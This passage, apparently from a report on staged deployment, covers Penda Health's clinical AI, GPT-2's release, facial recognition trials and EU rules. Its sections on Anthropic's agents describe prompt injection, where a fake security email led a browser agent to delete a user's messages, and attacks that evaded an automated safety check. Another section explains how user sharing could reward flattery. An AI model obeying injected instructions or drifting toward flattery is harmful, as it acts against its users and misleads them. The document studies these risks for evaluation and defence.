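For conflicts between people, van de Poel adds negotiation and deliberation. He warns that a negotiated compromise may suit the most powerful parties and still be morally unacceptable. Deliberation can aim at what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on what to do, but for different reasons. For example, a parent worried about privacy and a head teacher worried about storage costs might both want a school chatbot to delete its records every term.

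### What to write down before a stage begins

After months of work on a revision, almost any result can look good enough to its makers. A gate helps only if they have committed themselves to it beforehand. A usable one specifies:

- the measures that will decide, with at least one for each value in the conflict;
- the limit for each measure, both overall and for particular groups;
- how many cases or weeks the stage needs before anyone judges it;
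- who makes the decision;
- what happens if the system fails, or if the evidence is unclear;
- which later changes send the system back to an earlier stage.

The team that built a system knows it best but usually wants to release it, so someone who doesn't depend on the launch should decide whether to widen its use. The people affected should help set the limits, because a limit such as "at most 150 journeys" is a value judgement, while checking results against it is mostly technical.

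Developers have to repeat tests that a system passed before it was revised, because a change that fixes one fault can cause another. In Amsterdam, reweighting reduced one bias, but others appeared in live use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for a case involving Claude Code, a programming agent. In auto mode, a separate automated check blocks actions that look dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the check, and Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new check caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

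Across both sets, the old check missed 12% of attacks. At that rate, it would miss 120 of 1,000 attacks. The revision would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 that the old check caught. A team that reran only the 120 failures would see the improvement but not the new misses. Testing on new attacks also mattered, because a developer can easily make a revision that fixes only the cases it has been shown.

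A developer can test each change on stored data, add a silent trial when the model changes, and return to a small live group when the change may affect how people behave. Repeating a live trial after every change of wording would be too slow.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers rather than doctors. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda developed AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during a visit and point out possible mistakes.

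In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to press a button to get advice. Penda audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, which gave it confidence to continue. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). The harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 cases. The tool also fully removed a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 cases. If the true rate of harmful advice was 7.8%, the probability of finding none in 100 random cases would be less than one in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two reviews. The reviewers probably had different standards for harm. A gate that requires "no unsafe advice" therefore also has to specify who judges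 and by what criteria.

*A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that officers pressed the button to use the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, though the share rose from 4% to 47% in that time. The study warns that overconfident staff may not ask for help, and an officer who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to press the button.

Penda's second version, from January 2025, ran by itself. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell offered advice the officer could ignore, and a red alert appeared on the screen until the officer acknowledged it. This addressed overconfidence but created a conflict between catching errors and protecting the officers' attention. Officers may start to ignore alerts that come too often, as Meta's engineers did. Penda made many revisions to manage this:

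| Problem | How Penda found it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice came after the officer had explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it was awkward | Testing before release | The model ran each time the officer left a section of the notes |
| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Testing before release | Acknowledgements no longer triggered the model |
| Red alerts demanded more detailed patient histories than was practical | Early testing | A more lenient limit for histories, though missing vital signs still turned the alert red |
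| Officers waited in case an alert was coming | Early testing | The green tick |
| Alerts asked for tests the clinics didn't have | Surveys and discussions during the first month of live use | New instructions for the model |
| Advice arrived late because many officers were using the tool at once | Watching officers at work during the first month | Faster software, with answers in under three seconds on average |

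The last fault depended on the number of users, which is why earlier tests had not revealed it.

#### The comparison of early 2025

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. For officers without the tool, the model ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used the tool.

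At first, showing officers the alerts made little difference, and between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert either way. In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Colleagues at each clinic coached the officers, and managers told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. Penda also asked officers to write their notes during the visit, so that advice came before the patient went to collect medicine. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

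| Type of error | Reduction in February, before active deployment | Reduction in March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not statistically significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not statistically significant) | 12.7% |

The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Both figures are high, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. They also judged the notes without seeing the patients, so an assistant that prompts officers to write more may improve the notes more than the care.

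Penda had improved the software in February and coached the officers in March, so the study can't show how much each change contributed. It does show that an early result can understate how well a tool will work once people know how to use it. If Penda had decided at the end of February whether to keep the system, it might have dropped a useful one.

#### Attention, judgement and what patients want

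The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so a busy clinic might have to choose between fewer errors and shorter queues. Officers also complained about particular alerts. One said the tool flagged injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

Ranking officers by how many alerts they resolved encouraged them to read the alerts, but it also gave them a reason to comply with wrong ones, because Penda's measure would count a justified refusal as a failure. It would be fairer to have physicians review a sample of refusals and count only the unjustified ones. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, which is some evidence that they were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

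Patients' wishes could also conflict with their welfare. In an unplanned analysis by Korom and colleagues, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine. Some patients presumably wanted a prescription they didn't need. A clinic that judged AI Consult by whether patients sought care elsewhere might therefore have counted good prescribing against it.

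On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Staff filed 12 safety reports, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

#### The 2026 trial and the decision to expand

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a second trial, which enrolled patients from April to July 2025. The trial counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that had not cleared up. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%).

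After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

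An expert panel again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. It also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought their response was justified in 28%. The trial used no extra incentives to follow the advice. This may have reduced the effect, but the result is probably closer to what another clinic could expect. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the earlier study may not be inevitable.

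Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would require about 139,000 people. At this trial's pace of about 9,700 people in twelve weeks, that would take more than three years, and Penda would probably have changed models by then. Requiring proof that each version improves health before widening its use would therefore probably block every version.

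Mateen is nevertheless working to bring the tool to other countries, and Korom told TIME that the 2025 results had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda". The case for wider use is reasonable, since the model costs four cents a patient and officers seem to make better decisions with it. But Penda already had good software, regular audits and staff to do the coaching. A clinic network elsewhere should first run the tool silently on its own patients and have a panel review the advice. It could then give the tool to randomly chosen clinics first, so that the expansion provides some of the missing evidence about its effect on patients' health.

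### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, later called Claude in Chrome, to 1,000 paying users. It can read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms on a user's behalf. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or email to make the agent act against the user's wishes. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which the agent followed instructions in an email disguised as a security notice and deleted the user's messages without asking.

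When Anthropic ran 123 test cases with the agent acting autonomously, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The company blocked some kinds of sites, including financial services, and had the agent ask before it published, bought or shared anything sensitive. It said internal testing could not reproduce the way people really browse. The software developer Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without complete protection was a good idea.

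According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the company then extended access to 10,000 users on 16 September, to the rest of the waiting list on 29 September, to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to all paying users on 18 December. It ended the beta stage in 2026.

Each expansion in 2025 also added new abilities. In September, for example, the agent became able to handle longer tasks and then to work across several tabs, and in November it could carry out a whole approved plan without asking further questions. Each time, more people were using a more powerful product, so experience with the previous group was only partial evidence about the next. The small pilot was also a poor guide to how often attacks would occur, because criminals have little reason to target 1,000 people and more reason as the number of users grows.

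Anthropic said better test results had informed the November expansion. But before the pilot it had set no public target figure, saying only that it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero". Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the agent had met a preset target or the company had decided the current rate was low enough. The tests also changed, so the rates below do not form a single series.

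| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 fixed cases | Model used at the launch | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: an automated attacker with 100 tries in each setting | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026: stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with safeguards from November 2025 |
| The same 2026 attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with newer safeguards |

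The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The company retired its original test after the newest models resisted every attack in it. On the harder test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about twelve times as often as they had in November, even with the safeguards of that time. Differences in grading and settings may explain part of the increase. The low rate in November showed only that the agent resisted the attacks Anthropic knew about then, and the same is true of the 0% for Opus 5. When attackers adapt, a test used to decide whether to widen deployment needs new attacks each time.

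#### Autonomy and asking permission

An agent that asks before every step gives its user control but takes up the time it was supposed to save. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that the obvious compromise, asking often and letting users approve quickly, protects people less than it seems to. Users approved 97% of its permission requests. The company also hired 1,053 testers and showed each one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused about 5% of the time.

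The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents work for longer. But the difference is large, and the pattern resembles Penda's experience with alerts. Users were much more careful with bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic has since let the browser agent take actions that pass an automated check for safety and consistency with the user's request. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says the agent still asks before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as a purchase. In van de Poel's terms, this change respecifies control. Users no longer approve each click, but they set the task and decide the most important steps. Users who want to see everything an agent does may reasonably reject that specification, and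 Anthropic has kept a manual approval setting for them.

### GPT-2 and the history of staged release

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 became the best-known early example of staged release for language models. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (weights), in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the pauses between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

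Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three sizes of GPT-2. The May model scored 6.07 out of 10, the August model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

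Most of these findings came from research with partners, who could have done much of it without a public release. OpenAI could learn whether people would misuse the smaller models only by releasing them publicly, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plan for the largest one. This set a criterion in advance, but a vague one, because OpenAI didn't say how much misuse would be too much.

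The pauses also worked only while OpenAI was ahead. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology records that several researchers replicated the work in whole or in part during 2019, and larger models were public by November. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Staging can also fail because of a leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

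The restricted releases of 2026 are mainly meant to keep capable models away from people who might misuse them, so developers choose users they can trust, such as established organisations. To learn about value conflicts, a developer also needs users who resemble the eventual public, including teenagers, lonely people and those who are bad at spotting errors. A model could serve trusted organisations well for months without the developer learning whether it flatters people or refuses reasonable medical questions. If the developer later opens the model to everyone, it should treat that as a new stage and begin with small groups, however long the restricted release has lasted.

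### User feedback as an unstated reward

Each stage produces material for the next revision, including the system's own past answers. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when developers train a new model on answers that users of the old one chose to keep or share. People tend to share answers they like, so their choices act as a reward even if the developers didn't design one.

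The researchers simulated this with puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order:

1. A small language model tried 1,000 puzzles of one kind.
2. A program took the place of users and discarded every wrong solution.
3. The researchers combined the correct solutions with those from earlier rounds and kept the shortest for each puzzle.
4. They trained the model on these solutions and repeated the process.

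After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many puzzles of two kinds as it had at the start, and five times as many of the third kind. It also found longer solutions than before, so it had learned more than how to format its answers.

Corrêa and colleagues proved that this amounts to reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*. Training on an answer changes the model in the direction ∇ log π(*y*|*x*), which makes that answer more likely. A standard method of reinforcement learning, REINFORCE, multiplies this direction by the reward *R* and averages over all the answers:

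average of *R* × ∇ log π(*y*|*x*).

If *R* is 1 for answers that users keep and 0 for the rest, the discarded answers contribute nothing to the update, which points in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers alone. Answers from earlier versions need an extra weight, because the current model would produce them with a different probability.

With puzzles, the reward is harmless because the program accepts only correct solutions. Real users may keep an answer because it is right, or because it is funny or takes their side. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering and users are twice as likely to keep those. If each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on, the flattering share rises to 33%, then 50%, 67% and 80% over four generations. These numbers are invented, and the change would be slower in practice because real training data includes much other material.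 But developers could cause this shift without intending it or knowing that they had added a reward, whereas OpenAI knew it had added one when it used thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o.

Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a hidden reward could work against a model's safety training. Their experiments don't test this, since they involved neither real users nor safety training. They also suggest that selection by users might delay the decline in quality that can occur when models learn from their own unfiltered output.

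A developer can reduce the danger by recording where its training examples came from and why someone kept them. Anthropic, for instance, trains its browser agent on attacks that succeeded against earlier models, including some from real use. Because that criterion is explicit, the company can debate whether it is the right one. The developer also needs tests that don't depend on what users liked, and should compare each new model with a fixed early version as well as with the previous one. In the invented example, no single generation adds more than 17 percentage points of flattery, so a check that allowed a rise of 20 points over the previous model would pass all four generations.

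## The ethics and law of testing on the public

A developer who tries out an AI system in live use is experimenting on people, even if they call it a product launch. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, applies this idea to new technology in general. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass was experimental in this sense when it came out, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. Releasing an experimental technology is a social experiment however it is done, so he would prefer that people do it deliberately, in small steps, and be ready to change course.

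His conditions for such experiments come from medicine. He took four principles of medical ethics and checked them against three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. He then adapted the rules to technology, where some risks are unknown, nobody can list everyone affected, and often no single experimenter is in charge. This produced sixteen conditions:

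| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about risks first; monitor the experiment while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop it; contain risks; scale up deliberately; keep the set-up flexible; don't weaken society's ability to cope with surprises |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
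| Respect for persons | Inform people; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them more, or make sure they benefit in particular; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it |

Van de Poel intends each condition to hold unless there is a stronger moral reason against it. The condition about benefits is weak, since almost any product gives someone reason to expect a benefit. Medical codes require the benefits to justify the risks, but van de Poel drops this requirement because nobody can calculate the balance when some risks are unknown. Protecting people therefore depends mostly on the other conditions.

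### The conditions that are hardest to meet

A robotaxi passenger can agree to the ride, but the cyclist in the next lane has no say. Van de Poel gives three reasons why individual consent doesn't work in such cases. The developer can't find everyone who might be affected. Even if it could, each person would have a veto, however much the others stood to gain. And informed consent requires information about the risks, which may not exist yet. He therefore replaces individual consent with public information and approval by a democratic body. Because a majority could still impose unacceptable burdens on a few people, he adds the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, along with the conditions of justice.

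Amsterdam let welfare applicants opt out of its pilot, but it overrode its Participation Council and did not ask the elected city council to vote. Companies usually don't seek democratic approval. The conditions make sense only if they become stricter as the possible harm grows, since it would be absurd to require a parliamentary vote before an A/B test of a button's colour. A test of whether a chatbot should encourage people to confide in it deserves more outside approval than a test of its menu.

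A pilot with 1,000 users can harm more than 1,000 people, because the system can also affect people who don't use it. A browser agent, for example, can send a false accusation to someone who has never heard of the pilot. The developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the system is able to do as well as who can use it, such as by letting the agent draft messages but not send them.

An operator also has to be willing to stop an experiment. A company that earns money from a pilot, or a politician who has announced it, has a reason to continue, so someone else should have the authority to end it.

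Developers often choose participants because they are easy to reach or in no position to refuse. It is fairer to choose people who would benefit if the system worked and who have a real alternative if they decline. Excluding vulnerable people protects them during the trial but may leave them with a product never tested on people like them. For a chatbot that teenagers will use, a sensible order is to test with adults first and then with a small group of teenagers who have extra protection.

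### London's trials of live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) examines the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. The researchers had outside funding and the Met's full cooperation.

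| What happened to the matches | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches that could be analysed | 42 |
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate. That figure counts every match except the eight confirmed ones as an error, including four matches to people whose identity nobody checked. If all four were correct, the error rate would be 71%. The police could also divide the errors by the number of people who walked past the cameras, which would make the system look nearly perfect. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know how often the match was right when people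 were stopped, which was eight times out of 22, or 36%.

The officers were supposed to catch the software's mistakes. If the 16 matches they rejected were all wrong, they caught 16 of the 30 known errors. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". In one deployment, officers on the street with handheld devices often overruled the control room when it decided against a stop, but never when it decided in favour of one.

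#### A trial and a police operation at once

The Met was both testing a technology and looking for wanted people, and these aims called for different deployment times. In Soho, serious violence was concentrated between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., especially at weekends. The deployments took place on a Monday and Tuesday between about 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., partly because the evaluators needed to measure how the cameras performed in daylight. The timing was reasonable for a technical test, but it weakened the argument that scanning faces was necessary to fight violent crime.

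The two aims also conflicted over consent. Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019) includes the Met's statement that it used the technology openly, with leaflets, posters and officers who explained it. Fussey and Murray confirm that officers did much of this, but informing people is not getting their consent. At one site in Soho, people passed the cameras before they reached the signs. Elsewhere they had a few seconds to decide. In Stratford, anyone who wanted to avoid the cameras had to walk an extra 18 minutes or pay to go through the Underground station.

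A researcher would normally treat avoiding the cameras as declining to take part, but a police officer may find it suspicious. On 31 January 2019 in Romford, officers made eight arrests, only two of which followed matches by the main cameras. Four began with someone avoiding the cameras, and three of those were for drug offences, although the police had justified the deployment as a way to tackle violent crime. The fourth person was wanted for a serious offence, so the officers' suspicion was sometimes well founded. The trial ended early that day because so many officers were busy with arrests of people who had refused to walk past the cameras.

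The Met could have learned the software's error rate less intrusively, before using it to stop people. In Berlin, the authorities had put volunteers on the watchlist, so they could tell correct matches from wrong ones without stopping anyone. The Met held a trial of this kind only in April 2019, after its ten deployments. Van de Poel's first condition would have required the trial to come first. The Met's evaluators reasonably objected that the trial taught them little about policing, because volunteers don't try to avoid the cameras when they see a sign, but the error rate could still be measured without that behavior.

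No statute explicitly authorised the Met's trials. European human rights law requires any interference with privacy to have a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities will use it. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a similar case, Bridges, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

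### From test deployments to permanent cameras

The Met began regular use of live facial recognition in 2020. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. The software's mistake is understandable, since brothers can look alike, but the officers' response is more worrying because their judgement was supposed to be the safeguard against such errors.

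Thompson and Silkie Carlo, head of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's September 2024 policy and lost in April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy permits live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security such as at major events, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a proportionality assessment for each use. The court found these constraints clear enough to prevent arbitrary use.

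The ruling does not settle whether the practice is justified. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the police's equality duty, and the court said it was not judging the technology's merits. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) considers what this narrow challenge left unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the judgment that an appeal was planned.

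Meanwhile, the Met had run a six-month pilot in Croydon with cameras fixed to structures such as lampposts. According to Met figures reported in SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. One arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender, which shows that the cameras can help catch dangerous people. But to judge whether the cameras were worth using, the public would also need the number of wrongful stops and an estimate of how many arrests the same officers would have made without them.

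The Met announced in June 2026 that it would extend its live facial recognition cameras to the West End and Soho. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that the commissioner argued policing will fail unless the police are allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) said the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation. By October the Met was planning permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a digest of surveillance news.

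Another trial began in November. It gives 100 officers facial recognition on their mobile devices for six months, according to Privacy International (2026). The officers can photograph suspects without consent and compare the photos with a million custody pictures, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). In 2019, Carlo told Fussey and Murray that the technology would inevitably move to mobile devices.

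#### The objection that pilots become permanent

Critics of pilots say such histories show how objections are put off until they seem too late. An organisation calls a new practice a pilot, so objections seem premature. By the end, it has bought equipment, trained staff and collected success stories. The next proposal looks modest because it is only one step beyond current practice. Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told Fussey and Murray that people saw the Met's trials as "a policing operation that grows and evolves". Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, said the police tend to regard a trial as something they do before using a technology, whereas he thought it should end in a decision about whether to use it.

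One reply is that a successful pilot is supposed to lead to wider use, so expansion alone proves nothing. Some pilots, such as Amsterdam's, end in withdrawal. The London trials, and the criticism and lawsuits that followed, probably helped produce the stricter rules that the High Court accepted. Wiles himself said the Met's methods had improved during the trials.

This reply works only if a bad result could have stopped the project. Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for testing whether the technology was useful to the police, and 14 wrongful stops out of 22 did not prevent its adoption. The software may have improved a great deal since then, which is a reason to run a new trial with a clear standard.

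Several safeguards would make a pilot easier to end:

- Permission expires on a fixed date unless a body that doesn't run the system renews it.
- The operator publishes, before the start, the results that would count as failure.
- Outside experts review the results, and the operator publishes them even if they are bad. Wiles asked for publication and peer review.
- Nobody suffers a penalty for avoiding the test.
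- The operator signs no long contract until after the decision.

Expiry is probably the most valuable of these because it makes the operator argue for continuing the pilot, instead of leaving opponents to get it stopped. Fussey and Murray also want national leadership on whether such trials should take place at all, so that police forces don't have to make up the rules themselves. Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament has legislated.

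### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for purposes such as hiring, welfare decisions and policing, and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its deadlines:

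| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Each member state has at least one regulatory sandbox in operation | By 2 August 2027 |
| The European Commission issues guidance on monitoring plans | By 2 September 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare | From 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use have to comply | By 2 August 2030 |

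Other high-risk systems on the market before these rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to rush from a pilot to a full release before December 2027, which is the opposite of what staged testing requires.

#### Testing before sale

Chapter VI of the Act defines a regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework in which a public authority lets companies develop and test innovative AI, sometimes in real-world conditions. The company and the authority agree on a plan for a time-limited test. The authority can suspend the test if no other measure will reduce a serious risk. Companies that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for harm to other people.

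Companies can also test high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The Act exempts most research and testing before sale, but not real-world testing, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 60 originally covered only high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and the Omnibus extended it to AI in many regulated products. The new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

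A company has to submit a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. A test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by another six. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. If the company can't deal with a serious incident, it must stop the test. The authority can also suspend or end the test.

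These rules meet many of van de Poel's conditions, but they leave out some indirect stakeholders. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who "participates" in it, which may not include a neighbour or a passer-by. The rules also don't require an elected body to approve the test.

Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the subjects. London's deployments would have failed that requirement because wrong matches led officers to stop people. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

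The Omnibus added a separate article that lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft, trains and machinery, under a plan agreed with an authority. It adopts most of the conditions in Article 60, but not the one requiring that decisions be reversible. The omission is understandable because a collision can't be reversed, but it leaves the condition out where irreversible physical harm is most likely. Member states must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

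#### Monitoring and recall after sale

Once a high-risk system is on the market, its provider must monitor it according to a plan and report serious incidents. These are deaths or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider usually has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure. An authority can order corrections, withdraw the system from sale or recall it, which can mean disabling it for those who already have it.

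The articles on monitoring and reporting applied from August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems and will probably have little effect until December 2027, when the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start to apply. For many systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, the provider reports to the EU's AI Office, which can also order a recall after notifying the national authority.

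An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk under the Act. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must still report serious incidents, but a gradual rise in flattery would not clearly count as one, and a company needs no permit to A/B test a more flattering model. The Act therefore covers value conflicts like Amsterdam's much better than those like ChatGPT's.

### US agencies and California's roads

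The US federal government regulates its own agencies' pilots through memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Agencies must follow minimum practices when they use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. These practices include testing beforehand, assessing the impact, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system.

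Pilots are exempt from the memorandum's full requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The agency should still inform people and let them choose whether to take part when possible, and follow the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to try a system before building a full compliance process. But the memorandum doesn't say how large or long a pilot may be, and the officer who certifies it works for the agency that wants it. An agency could therefore keep a system in a "pilot" for years unless someone inside objects. The memorandum doesn't apply to private companies.

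California regulates driverless cars in steps. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment to the public. A company has to specify the roads and conditions its cars can handle. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company can carry passengers and charge them.

The department can suspend a permit or restrict it, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, although city officials objected. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department had Cruise halve its fleet. San Francisco had no power to make either decision, so the people who shared the streets with the cars depended on state officials.

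| Trial | What limits it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | An agreed plan and a limited time | The company or the supervising authority |
| EU real-world test under Article 60 | An approved plan, consent, reversible decisions, and six months with one extension | The company or the national authority; each participant can leave |
| US federal agency pilot | Limited scale and duration, without fixed figures | The agency itself |
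| California's driverless cars | Permits for each step, and approved roads and conditions | The company or the state regulators |
| Live facial recognition in London | The Met's own policy and general law | The Met, a court or Parliament |

Of these, only California's system requires a company to get new permission from an outside regulator for each major step. London's is the weakest in this respect because the Met decides both whether to run a trial and whether to expand the practice.

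### Harms that a small trial cannot contain

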